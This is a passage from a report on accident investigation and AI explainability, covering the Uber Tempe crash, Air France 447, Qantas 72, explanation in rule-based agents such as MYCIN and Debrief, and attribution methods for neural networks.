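| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ends; alarm sounds; plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Not listed | Not listed | Operator turns the wheel; car at 39 mph |

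The system detected the woman in plenty of time and kept tracking her, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, when it classed her as a "bicycle". The NTSB traced this to how Uber's engineers had designed the prediction. The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a likely goal for that type of object. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would probably continue along it. But whenever the classification changed, the system ignored the earlier positions. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary.

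The entries at 2.6 and 2.5 seconds show the effect. At 2.6 seconds, the system classified the woman as a "bicycle" with no tracking history and predicted that she would stay where she was. A tenth of a second later, it had a short history for her again and predicted that she would ride along the lane beside the car. She was walking across the road the whole time. The system already held the positions that would have revealed this, much as the newer weather report was already on board the invented flight.

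Uber had also not designed the system to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system assigned such pedestrians no explicit goal, although it could have predicted the woman's crossing from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

The one-second delay was another deliberate choice. Uber added this "action suppression" because false alarms might make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but no alarm sounded when the delay began. If the system then calculated that braking within its limits could not prevent a collision, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to make the impact less severe.

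The NTSB's figures suggest that the delay mattered less than the prediction. Uber allowed braking to increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Starting from zero, braking at that limit takes only about 8 mph off a car's speed in 1.2 seconds, and about 0.2 mph in the 0.2 seconds that remained after the delay. Removing the delay and letting the system brake would have reduced the impact speed, but the car would still have hit her at well over 30 mph. The system had lost the chance to avoid her during the 4.4 seconds before it recognised the emergency.

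The timeline depends heavily on data from Uber, the company whose design was in question. The NTSB could partly check this data against records from the Volvo's own control modules, which covered the car's movements just before and after the impact, and the two agreed. This supports the speeds in the table but does not independently confirm the classifications, which only Uber's system produced.

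Volvo and Uber both ran simulations of the crash. Volvo tested how its factory-fitted emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving, would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber tested its software from September 2018, which identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. By then, Uber had changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake without the delay. Uber's result is good evidence that these changes together would have worked in this case, but it does not show how much each one contributed.

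The record of the operator, whom prosecutors later charged, was just as detailed. A camera facing her showed that she looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Records showed that the phone was streaming a television programme. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

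But much of what the NTSB criticised was not in the crash data. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one the previous autumn. It also rarely reviewed the recordings of its operators after trips, although these might have alerted it to problems.

The timeline also gives each label but not the features in the lidar data that made the classifier switch from "vehicle" to "other" and back. The NTSB could explain the faulty predictions because engineers had written a short, explicit rule about discarding history, but a trained network doesn't use a rule like that to choose a label.

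Other recordings from road accidents concern the handover between car and driver. *Driving mode transition information relative to collision investigation* (2026), from Britain's Department for Transport (DfT), describes an extended recording from another NTSB investigation. The car alerted the driver for five seconds, then for eight, and then a third time with an instruction to put their hands on the wheel. Like DSSAD entries, such recordings can help establish whether the driver had fair warning, but they lack the classifications, which were the most useful part of the Tempe data.

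### Air France 447: the advice nobody recorded

Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The speed readings became unreliable and the autopilot disconnected. The two copilots, alone in the cockpit while the captain rested, lost control of the flight path. The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

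The recorders lay on a plain 3,900 metres below the surface, and search teams did not recover them until May 2011. The flight data recorder still held about 1,300 kinds of measurement, but these did not include the flight director's advice, which the BEA wanted to know. The flight director displays a pair of crossbars on each pilot's main screen, and the pilot follows them by raising or lowering the nose and banking left or right. It is much simpler than an electronic crew member but has a similar role, since it proposes an action and leaves the pilot to carry it out.

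The recorder stored whether the flight director's crossbars were visible and usually which mode the flight director was in, but not the position of the crossbars. It also did not store the airspeed shown on the right-hand screen, where the pilot flying sat, because the rules required only the values displayed to the left-hand pilot. This gap affected both sides, because calculating the crossbars' position on either screen required the airspeed from the right-hand probe.

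The BEA therefore had to reconstruct the missing airspeed before it could reconstruct the advice. It combined the flight data with failure messages from the guidance computers and maintenance messages the aircraft had sent by data link. The right-hand probe began to freeze between 2:10:03.5 and 2:10:05, and stayed clear from 2:10:46 at the latest. It thawed at least once in between, but investigators could not tell exactly when. They drew up two histories, one with the probe frozen for the longest time the evidence allowed and one with it frozen for the shortest. They could not determine which was more likely.

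They then calculated the range of possible positions for the flight director bar that commands the nose up or down. The range was narrow enough to be useful for some periods, but for two short ones, of about four and ten seconds, they could establish only the upper limit.

Despite this uncertainty, investigators found that the crossbars had disappeared and returned several times without any action by the crew. At 2:10:47, four seconds before the stall warning began to sound continuously, they returned in a mode that aimed for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. They directed the pilots to raise the nose slightly, but recovering from a stall requires lowering it.

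The BEA thought the pilot had probably tried to follow the bars, partly because the nose stayed close to the commanded position and on average slightly above it. It suggested that the bars' return made them look trustworthy and the stall warning look false. In a recommendation about the design, however, it conceded that it was not certain the crew had followed them. Investigators can calculate approximately what was on the screen, but they could not determine from any recording what the pilot noticed or believed, and he could not be interviewed.

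Investigators can also draw a wrong conclusion from indirect evidence without anyone noticing. Before the recorders were found, the BEA had only the messages sent by data link, and it took one of them to mean that the crew had selected a different display mode. The flight data later showed that they had not. The BEA had misunderstood what triggers that message, and it corrected the error in its final report.

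The BEA recommended that European and American regulators require aircraft to record the position of the crossbars and the flight information on the right-hand screen. It also asked them to consider requiring aircraft to record the air data from every source that their systems use. It repeated an older request to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, for a camera that would film the whole instrument panel, along with strict rules to keep the images confidential. It complained that investigators had been asking for such cameras for about ten years without real progress.

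Cameras remain contentious. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2025) advised the agency against requiring them for airlines, but favoured them for helicopters in charter and commuter service. The committee, made up of operators, manufacturers, unions and others, was worried about crews' privacy and the misuse of recordings. It also warned that images are so compelling that investigators may not realise they have misread them.

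An electronic crew member could avoid part of this dispute by logging the contents of its own screen, as in the invented log of the diversion. Nobody's face would be filmed, and investigators could read what the program had proposed instead of having to calculate it. They would still need other evidence to find out whether the screen was working and whether the pilot had read it.

### Qantas 72: a fault with no known trigger

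On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when its nose dropped without warning. Passengers and crew who were not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The captain pulled back on his control stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again, though less violently.

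The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traced the nose-down command to the flight control computers. The computers were responding to false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. Lowering the nose would have made sense if those readings had been true.

The aircraft had three units that supplied this angle, so that it could tolerate a fault in one. The flight control computers compared all three values and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those two differed greatly from the others, the computers ignored new readings for 1.2 seconds and used a value from memory. That protected the aircraft against an isolated false reading, or "spike". But on this flight unit 1 was sending repeated spikes. The method could not handle spikes 1.2 seconds apart, because a new one could arrive just as the computers stopped using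 the value from memory.

Investigators also worked out that the spikes probably arose because the processor in unit 1 sometimes attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. An altitude value, for example, could leave the unit labelled as an angle of attack. The unit sent the false air data to other systems as valid. The crew received a fault message about unit 1, but it concerned a different part of the unit, and none of their many warnings pointed to a problem with the flight controls before the nose dropped.

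Investigators still do not know what made the processor start mislabelling data. The ATSB considered a software bug, corrupted software, faulty hardware, heat and vibration, and interference from electronic equipment on board or from outside, and found each of them unlikely. A naval radio station near the flight's route was an obvious possible source of interference, and Australian Aviation reported in 2009 that investigators had arranged a flight around it to test the idea. The remaining possibility was that a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip in the processor, but the ATSB had too little evidence to say whether this had happened.

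The fault was very hard to study. Switching the unit off and on again cleared it, and the unit's built-in tests could not detect it in the air data. It had occurred only three times in more than 128 million hours of operation. At that average rate, a single unit on a test bench would show the fault about once in 4,900 years. The wait might be shorter for the two units involved, which the ATSB thought were unusually susceptible, but it would still be far too long for an ordinary test programme.

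Airbus could prevent another accident of this type without knowing the trigger. It redesigned how the flight control computers handle the angle of attack, so that repeated spikes from one unit could no longer cause such a command. The unit's manufacturer could not reliably remove a fault whose mechanism it did not know, so it improved the unit's ability to detect the problem.

Investigators could say which data the computers had used, why the safeguard had failed and who could correct it. They could also say that peer reviews, safety assessments and tests in the early 1990s had all missed the flaw. They could not trace the causes back to their start. This distinction matters for accountability because a forum that insisted on a full explanation before anyone acted would have left the aircraft flying with the same weakness.

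### Data that investigators have but cannot readily read

The flight control computers on flight 72 used mislabelled numbers, and investigators can face a similar problem when they have the right numbers but don't know how they were encoded. A flight data recorder stores a string of bits, so investigators need a document showing which bits hold the airspeed and how to convert them to knots. A stored value of 1,500 means 150 knots if each step is a tenth of a knot, but 375 knots if each step is a quarter.

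Irish investigators had this sort of difficulty after an accident at Shannon Airport on 15 September 2022. The pilot of a Eurocopter EC 155 B lost control while flying the helicopter low along a taxiway towards its parking area. Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit published its findings in AAIU (2025). On the same day, in its *Safety Recommendation IRLD2025006* (2025), it asked EASA to review flight data recorder installations approved since 2009 that predate the agency's June 2021 standard for large helicopters, and to correct any gaps in how operators handle, preserve and use the recordings.

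EASA replied on 30 January 2026 that it already knew about the issue. Its 2021 guidance requires designers to give operators adequate decoding documents and maintenance instructions, but only for new approvals, because EASA had decided that forcing changes to existing installations would be disproportionate. It had also published a safety bulletin on the subject, and did not consider the problem serious enough for a mandatory order. In response to the recommendation, however, it started a review with the companies that hold the older approvals and promised the Irish unit the outcome by the end of 2026.

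That leaves a long period in which an aircraft can carry a working recorder, comply with the rules and still produce data that delay an investigation. Electronic crew members could worsen the problem, because their software is likely to change more often than a recorder installation. If the invented planner had logged its rejection of airport A as "reason 17", an investigator would need the list of reasons for version 4.2. The same number might have a different meaning in the list for version 4.3, and the investigator could not tell that from the log alone.

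Good documentation doesn't help investigators if the data no longer exist. In January 2025 an Aer Lingus Airbus A320 had an incident on approach to Dublin, and the airline took two months to report it. By then the recorder data were gone, according to AeroCorner's *Aer Lingus Took Two Months to Report a Cockpit Scare*, so investigators had to piece together events they could otherwise have replayed.

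## How does an agent built from rules and goals explain itself?

A symbolic agent makes all its decisions with explicit rules or plans written by people, like the rule that made Uber's test car discard an object's earlier positions. The agent applies these rules or plans to facts it stores in a form a person can read.

Suppose the planner on the invented flight has the goal of landing at a suitable airport, and its stored facts include the fuel on board and the crosswind at each airport. One rule excludes any airport with a crosswind above 35 knots, and another excludes any airport where the aircraft would arrive with less than 1,500 kg of fuel. The planner then chooses the nearest remaining airport, which is B.

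If the planner saves each rule it applies and the facts that satisfied the rule, this trace is close to an explanation. It shows that the planner excluded airport A because its stored crosswind of 38 knots was above the limit, and chose B because it was the nearest airport left. Nobody has to guess the cause afterwards, because the recorded rules are the ones that produced the result. Researchers have been turning such traces into explanations since the 1970s, and have repeatedly found that people ask questions that can't be answered from the trace.

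### MYCIN: reading back the rules

In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) describe how MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infectious diseases, answered questions about its own reasoning. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked for rules that could establish the organism's identity and checked whether their conditions held. An unknown condition became a new goal, which MYCIN pursued by trying more rules or asking the doctor. It recorded these steps in a "history tree", which showed how each goal had led to the next, which rules had succeeded and why the others had failed.

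The doctor could move up the tree by typing WHY and down it by typing HOW. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN replied that the answer would help to determine the organism's category. It listed three conditions it had already established, including the organism's rod shape, and added that an infection caught outside hospital would then be strong evidence for one family of bacteria. Typing WHY again moved up a level, to the goal of identifying the organism. When the doctor used HOW to ask where the result of a laboratory stain had come from, MYCIN answered "You said so" and gave the number of the question the doctor had answered.

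MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it found the one rule that could have pointed to streptococcus and reported that the rule applied only to round organisms.

MYCIN produced its explanations by translating its rules into English. Engineers built every rule from a library of 60 basic elements, each with an English template, so MYCIN could translate a new rule without anyone writing an explanation for it. This also kept the explanations consistent with the program. When programmers write explanations separately, they can change the code and forget to update the text.

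On the invented flight, a pilot who asked a MYCIN-style planner how it knew the crosswind at A would have got report W1, and its age if the planner stored the observation time. That might have been enough to catch the error, but the pilot would have had to think to ask. No question about the tree would have brought up the newer report, W2, because no rule used it.

### XPLAIN: keeping the reasons for the rules

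In 1979 medical students and fellows tried out a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in large amounts. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes how they asked questions aloud and William Swartout answered them. The program could have answered some questions, such as how it had calculated a target, by translating its code into English. But it could not have answered one user who asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout knew that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis.

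The program's traces were also full of bookkeeping. For a patient with a thyroid disorder, it reported moving the disorder from one list to another and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, but it never plainly stated that it was going to cut the dose.

Swartout concluded that the medical reasons were missing because a programmer needs them to write the program, but the finished code runs without them. His system, XPLAIN, therefore used a second program to write the advisor and record how it did so. This second program had a model of causes and effects in the heart, and general principles of treatment, such as giving less of a drug if the patient has a condition that adds to one of the drug's dangers. It searched the model for such conditions, found low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a check for each into the advisor.

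If a doctor typed "why?" when XPLAIN's advisor asked for a patient's potassium level, the program could give a medical reason. Low potassium can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm through the same mechanism as too much digitalis, so the program reduces the digitalis dose when potassium is low. If the doctor then asked why it was asking for the calcium level, the program gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity to potassium.

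William Clancey, who helped develop MYCIN, saw the same gap in it. He argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that MYCIN's rules condensed deeper models of disease, and that only those models could justify the rules.

A trace of the invented diversion would likewise contain the 35-knot limit but not the reason for it. A record like XPLAIN's could supply that reason and also link the 14:02 weather snapshot to the design decision behind it. But someone would first have to enter the reasons, which might be bad ones.

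### Debrief: repeating the decision with something missing

Lewis Johnson's *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (1994) described a post-mission method of explanation in the same year that a Cambridge working group called for one. His system, Debrief, explained the decisions of TacAir-Soar, a program that flew fighters in simulated combat. More than 6,000 rules fired in a typical run, too many to read back to anyone. Debrief instead ran experiments to find out which features of the situation had mattered.

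In Johnson's example, a fighter on patrol detects an unknown aircraft on radar. A surveillance aircraft confirms that it is hostile, and the fighter closes in and destroys it with a missile. Afterwards, the user reads a summary of the mission, selects the line "I started using my weapons" and asks Debrief for an explanation.

1. It rebuilds the situation at the moment of the decision. It can do this because, during the flight, it saved each important decision along with everything that had changed since the one before.
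2. It runs TacAir-Soar on a copy of that situation, with no connection to the simulator, and checks that the program chooses to use its weapons again.
3. It deletes one feature of the situation and repeats the run. If the program now chooses a different action, the deleted feature mattered.
4. If that feature has parts of its own, it tests each part in the same way.
5. It reports the features that mattered, and any action that the program would have chosen without them.

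Debrief used seven of these altered runs to explain the weapons decision, two to establish that the enemy aircraft mattered and five to work out which facts about it did. Those facts included its identification as hostile, the permission to attack it under the rules of engagement, and the fighter's choice of a path for the interception. Debrief also reported that the program might instead have flown towards the enemy to get closer. The user could then ask why the program believed it had permission to attack. Debrief answered that the program had identified the aircraft electronically as hostile and that the surveillance aircraft had confirmed this.

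US Naval Reserve fighter pilots who tried Debrief found its explanations extremely helpful for checking how the simulated pilot behaved. They often wanted to question the simulated pilot's beliefs as well as its actions, so Johnson added that feature. He evaluated Debrief informally and gives no figures.

On the invented flight, Debrief would have identified the crosswind at A as the deciding factor. It could not have found the fault, because it can only delete facts that were in the planner's memory, and W2 was not. Johnson acknowledges that Debrief may also fail to detect when a program acted because some condition was absent, unless the programmers stored an explicit value such as "unknown".

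Deleting features one at a time can also hide reasons that duplicate each other. If the runway at A had also been closed, deleting either the crosswind or the closure alone would not have changed the planner's decision to exclude A, so Debrief would have classed neither as important.

### Explanations in army training

Johnson's work influenced Full Spectrum Command, a training game for US Army captains described in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004). The captain commands about 120 simulated soldiers, then watches a replay of the mission in an after-action review. Clicking on a soldier brings up a menu of questions about the soldier's platoon. If the captain asks about the platoon's mission, the answer might be that it is clearing a building by securing the perimeter and then assaulting.

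The system looks up its answers in a log of thousands of events, whereas Debrief repeated the decisions. It cannot explain why the platoon has to secure the perimeter before the assault, because the programmers stored the order of the steps without the reason, a problem Swartout had described 23 years earlier.

Early versions also answered questions about squads, the smaller units within a platoon. The designers removed those answers, partly to keep captains focused on platoons and partly because the answers revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. Removing them may be reasonable in a training game, where a captain could learn the wrong lesson. But an aircraft investigator would especially need any explanation that revealed a departure from approved procedure.

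Members of the same institute later built a new version and connected it to two simulators. Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues report in *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring* that it still could not answer any "why" questions. When a soldier threw a grenade into a room to suppress enemy fire before his team went in, the simulator had no record of that goal.

The log could also mislead. The game created a task and updated it four times within 0.002 seconds, only because it was filling in the details. Someone reading the log literally would think the soldier kept changing his mind. Gomboc and colleagues recommend that designers plan for explanation from the start by storing each action's goal, the conditions it requires and its effects.

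### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents already store goals and conditions explicitly. Their beliefs are stored facts, their desires are goals, and their intentions are the plans they have committed to. The terms come from the way people explain each other's behaviour. Tim Miller's review of the psychology, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), reports that people usually explain a deliberate act by the person's desires and beliefs, and sometimes by the person's values.

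Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, define a plan as having three parts:

plan = (trigger, context, body)

The agent adopts a plan when an event matches the plan's trigger and the agent's beliefs satisfy the context. The body lists the steps. For the invented diversion, the trigger would be the need to divert, and the context would be that A is unsuitable and B is within range. The steps would be to set course for B, tell air traffic control and prepare to land. Any of these steps can be a smaller plan with its own context.

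This structure helps keep explanations short. The agent may hold hundreds of beliefs, but the ones that matter to an action are mostly in the contexts of the current plan and the larger plans it belongs to. Wang and colleagues' method gathers only those conditions.

It also decides when to explain. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions its user would expect next. Before doing something that is not on the list, it explains the action and then adds it to the list. In a cockpit, this would spare the pilot an explanation of every routine radio call. But the pilot would also get no explanation the second time the planner turned away from an airport because of an old report, since the turn would already be on the list.

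Different people also need different amounts of detail, as Sherwood Jones expected. *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) proposes producing three levels of explanation from one log. Developers would read about events in the programming language, designers about beliefs, goals and intentions, and users about the task itself. The prototype covers the first two levels. The user level, which a pilot would need, is still future work.

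### Which explanations people prefer

Wang and colleagues based their method on a survey of 33 people at academic institutions. They read about a kitchen robot that did something unexpected. In one scenario, the user asks the robot to clear cups from the table, but it goes to the dishwasher first. The participants then rated how useful six kinds of explanation were.

| Content of the explanation | Average rating out of 5 |
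|---|---|
| The key conditions behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key conditions and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| A long account of the robot's beliefs | 3.88 |
| A long account of its intentions | 3.34 |
| The overall goal only | 1.59 |
| A single action only | 1.53 |

People disliked unnecessary detail in an explanation, but they disliked uninformative explanations far more. The long account of the agent's beliefs scored more than twice as high as the explanation that stated only its goal. Each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise roughly tripled the odds that people wanted an explanation.

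Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked people to imagine a phone assistant that buys them a bus ticket when they usually walk or cycle home. The most popular explanation included the assistant's beliefs that no bicycle was available and that there was money for the fare. It also included the assistant's priority: the bus was the fastest way home, and the assistant believed speed mattered most to the user. Including such a priority multiplied the odds of people preferring an explanation by about 11, compared with 2.3 for beliefs and 1.7 for goals.

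Describing how one step made the next possible cut the odds by about two-thirds. Only the longest explanation included such a description, so its length may have caused the drop. However, Winikoff and Sidorenko note that an earlier 20-participant study by Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer, *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, also found that people rarely chose explanations of this kind.

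The effect of an explanation also depends on who receives it. Abdulrahman and Richards gave university students a virtual adviser that suggested ways to reduce study stress. The students' intention to follow a suggestion depended partly on whether the adviser had cited beliefs, goals or both. It also depended on the students' circumstances, their relationship with the adviser and the behaviour it recommended.

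These studies measure what people like or intend to do, and in the two surveys the agent had made no mistake for anyone to find. On the invented flight, a pilot might well have liked the explanation "I chose B because a safe landing matters most", which states a priority but omits the faulty 38-knot figure. An explanation meant for accountability should therefore include the decisive beliefs, with their sources and ages, even if listeners would be content without them.

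### Where the rules run out

All these systems depend on knowledge that people enter by hand, so they work best in narrow fields. Debrief could describe or explain 66 types of event in air combat. To move it to another program, people had to specify which parts of that program's memory were relevant and which decisions Debrief should be able to explain. If nobody has written a rule about the age of weather reports, the planner will not check their age, and its explanation will not mention the omission.

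Explicit steps can also be hard to follow. The soldiers in both army simulators found their way with a standard search method that compares many possible routes. Gomboc and colleagues doubted that logging the search would produce a convincing explanation, because people do not plan routes that way. A diversion planner that compared 10,000 routes could correctly report that its choice scored best, but the pilot would learn little from that or from a list of the rejected routes.

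Symbolic AI, which EASA's latest proposed guidance covers, is still attractive to a regulator because an assessor can read the rules before approving the system, and an investigator can find the same rules in the trace afterwards.

A designer can also combine a symbolic planner with a language model, which handles ordinary text and speech much better than the planner does. The model might read weather reports and suggest airports, while the planner applies the rules and makes the decision. The planner's trace would explain the decision but not the suggestions. If the model never suggested airport A, the trace would contain no reason for rejecting it. If the model misread a crosswind of 28 knots as 38, the planner would exclude A under a correct rule and produce a clear explanation based on a false figure. The log would therefore need to include both the original reports and the facts the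 model extracted from them. To catch missing airports, the planner could check the model's suggestions against a full list.

Yan and colleagues suggest that their framework could extend to language-model agents through an added layer that describes the agent's behavior in terms such as beliefs and goals. In a BDI agent those terms refer to data the program used to make its choice, but for a language model they would be an interpretation that someone would have to test.

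## How far can a neural network's decision be explained from the inside?

Suppose the airline on the invented flight replaces its rule-based planner with a neural network trained on thousands of past diversions, and the network also rejects airport A and proposes B. An engineer can save every number the network computed. This trace is complete, since anyone with the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) could redo each calculation and arrive at B again. But the trace has no line such as "crosswind 38 knots, limit 35", because the network's first layer combines the crosswind with the fuel, the visibility and the other inputs, and each later layer combines the results again.

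Such numbers mean little to an investigator, partly because a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). In the diversion network, one neuron might react to strong crosswinds, short runways and night flights alike. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the study of such models to biology, because their mechanisms emerge without anyone programming them. Someone therefore has to construct an explanation from the trace, and may get it wrong.

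### What EASA asks designers to explain

EASA distinguishes item-level explanations, which cover the model itself, from output-level explanations, which cover a single result. "Why did the network propose B at 14:32?" is an output-level question, while "How does this network treat crosswinds in general?" is an item-level one. The airline would want the item-level question answered before letting its other aircraft fly with the same network. Item-level explanations are mainly for specialists, but output-level explanations can be simple enough for pilots too.

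Under objective EXP-03, the applicant must identify and document the methods that will provide these explanations. EASA does not prescribe any, but it points to examples from a 2021 study with the company Daedalean, which mostly concern networks that interpret images.

- At item level, the examples are pictures of the patterns that the network's filters detect, artificial images generated to show what it has learned, and the inputs that activate a given part of it most strongly.
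- At output level, they are a simple model that imitates the network close to one input, a display of the parts that responded to that input, and a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected the result.

EASA calls this material illustrative and expects it to change with research. Methods that highlight pixels don't apply to a diversion planner that takes numbers as input, so its designer would have to choose other methods and justify them.

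The agency also wants explanations to help establish that a model has no unintended behaviours. This is much harder than explaining a result, because an accurate explanation of one diversion is little help in predicting what the network would do in weather it has never encountered.

### Attribution: dividing the result among the inputs

Attribution methods give each input a share of the output, which tells an investigator where to look first. Many use Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs. The share of input i is

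φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and S stands in turn for every group of inputs without i, including the empty group. |S| is the group's size, and v(S) is the network's output when it receives only the inputs in S. The formula is equivalent to revealing the inputs one at a time, noting how much the output changes when input i appears, and averaging that change over every possible order.

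Most networks cannot run with an input missing, so the analyst substitutes another value, such as a typical one. Suppose the diversion network gives each airport a risk score and rejects any airport that scores above 60. Typical conditions are a crosswind of 10 knots and visibility of 10 km. The old report, W1, gives a crosswind of 38 knots and visibility of 3 km at A.

| Crosswind | Visibility | Risk score for A |
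|---|---|---|
| 10 knots (typical) | 10 km (typical) | 10 |
| 38 knots | 10 km (typical) | 50 |
| 10 knots (typical) | 3 km | 20 |
| 38 knots | 3 km | 80 |

The analyst can reveal two inputs in only two orders. Revealing the crosswind raises the score by 40 points if it comes first, from 10 to 50, and by 60 points if it comes after the visibility, from 20 to 80. The crosswind's share is the average, 50 points. Visibility adds either 10 or 30 points, so its share is 20. The two shares add up to the 70-point difference between the typical score and the actual one.

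An investigator would sensibly check the crosswind first. But the shares don't show that the crosswind figure was old, because its age was never an input.

The shares also depend on the stand-in. If the analyst uses the 28 knots from the newer report, W2, instead of the typical 10, and the network scores A at 30 in good visibility and 45 in poor visibility, the crosswind's share falls to 27.5 points and the visibility's rises to 22.5. The crosswind then accounts for 55 percent of the difference instead of 71 percent, although the network and its decision are the same. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the flight with different alternatives.

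The formula guarantees that the shares add up, so this is not evidence that they are useful. A better test is to change an input with a large share and run the network again. If the score hardly changes, either the attribution is misleading or another input carried the same information.

### An aviation case: predicting go-arounds

The European research project SafeOPS applied Shapley values to a tool that estimates, for air traffic controllers, whether an approaching aircraft will break off its landing and climb away (a go-around). A controller with early warning could, for example, hold back a departure from the same runway. The project's main model is an ensemble of decision trees rather than a neural network, but the combined effect of many trees is also hard to interpret.

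SafeOPS's *Human Interpretability Framework for the Selected User Stories* covers 227,044 approaches to Munich, of which 646 ended in a go-around. For predictions two nautical miles from the runway, the team cut the model's inputs from 152 to 22 to make it easier to interpret. The smaller model was right in 82 percent of its warnings and caught 33 percent of go-arounds. In the 20 percent of the data kept for testing, that means 42 go-arounds caught, 87 missed and nine false alarms.

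The team used SHAP, a software package that calculates or approximates Shapley values. At two miles, the most important inputs described how the aircraft was flying, especially its vertical speed and its energy (a combination of height and speed). A short gap to the aircraft in front also pushed some predictions towards a go-around. At eight miles, wind speed was the most important input, and weather and airport traffic mattered more than at two miles. The model caught only 5 percent of go-arounds at that distance. SafeOPS suggests this is partly because general conditions are less informative about a particular aircraft than its own flight path is.

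SHAP can explain single predictions, so it could show a controller why the tool had flagged a particular aircraft. Beller, Humm and colleagues (2022) chose it partly for this reason in *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*. Averaging the size of each input's contribution over all flights ranks the inputs for the whole model, so SHAP can serve both of EASA's levels.

The ranking describes the model, however, and SafeOPS warns against inferring the causes of go-arounds from it. For example, the flight's callsign ranked high in some of the Munich models. SafeOPS speculates that some airlines' crews may know the airport better, but the ranking may also reflect a coincidental pattern in the data.

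Attribution also doesn't show whether the data are correct. *Time in Advance Go-Around Predictions for Decision Support in Air Traffic Management* (Hernández, Beller and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, reported that the two-mile Munich model caught 54 percent of go-arounds. The team later found errors in the data caused by noisy sensor readings and by different flights sharing a callsign. Correcting them cut the number of Munich go-arounds from 773 to 646, and the new model with all its inputs caught 34 percent. Some of that drop may have other causes, because the earlier team had also added artificial go-arounds to its training data. The four-mile ranking of inputs changed too. Ground speed and the week of the year had been at the top, but the callsign and the runway replaced them, and a controller could have found a plausible explanation for either ranking.

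### Saliency maps that ignore the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) showed that some explanations of image networks barely depended on the network. The researchers made a saliency map for a trained network and another for an untrained network of the same design with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so a map that looks the same for both cannot reveal what the trained one learned. Maps from Guided Backprop, a popular method, and its variants hardly changed between the two networks. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using any trained model.

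People had found these maps convincing because the outline of a bird looks like a good reason for answering "bird". If a landing camera's network mistook a taxiway for a runway, such a map would outline the taxiway whatever the network had learned, so an engineer could not use it to find the fault.

Simple gradient maps, which measure how sensitive the result is to each pixel, changed a great deal when the network's weights were randomised, so they passed the test. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the test as a minimum requirement. A method that passes responds to the weights but may still represent them badly. Researchers still use the test, and the maps in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also changed strongly under it.

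### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that flips the decision

An investigator who wants to know what would have had to be different can look for a counterfactual explanation. If x is the actual input and f(x) the decision, the task is to find an altered input x′ that makes

distance(x, x′) as small as possible, with f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Suppose visibility stays at 3 km and the network's score for A falls to 59 when the crosswind is lowered to 32 knots, but is above 60 for any stronger crosswind. The explanation would be "the network would have accepted A if the crosswind had been 32 knots instead of 38". SafeOPS notes that people generally prefer explanations that contrast one case with another. This one is also easy to use, because an investigator who sees that W2 gave 28 knots has an immediate reason to suspect that the old report changed the outcome.

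The suspicion still needs checking, because a network can behave irregularly and might reject A again at 28 knots. Running the network with W2 settles the question. Counterfactuals are unusually easy to disprove this way. The explanation is false if the altered input does not flip the decision, and the change it describes is not the smallest if a smaller one also flips it.

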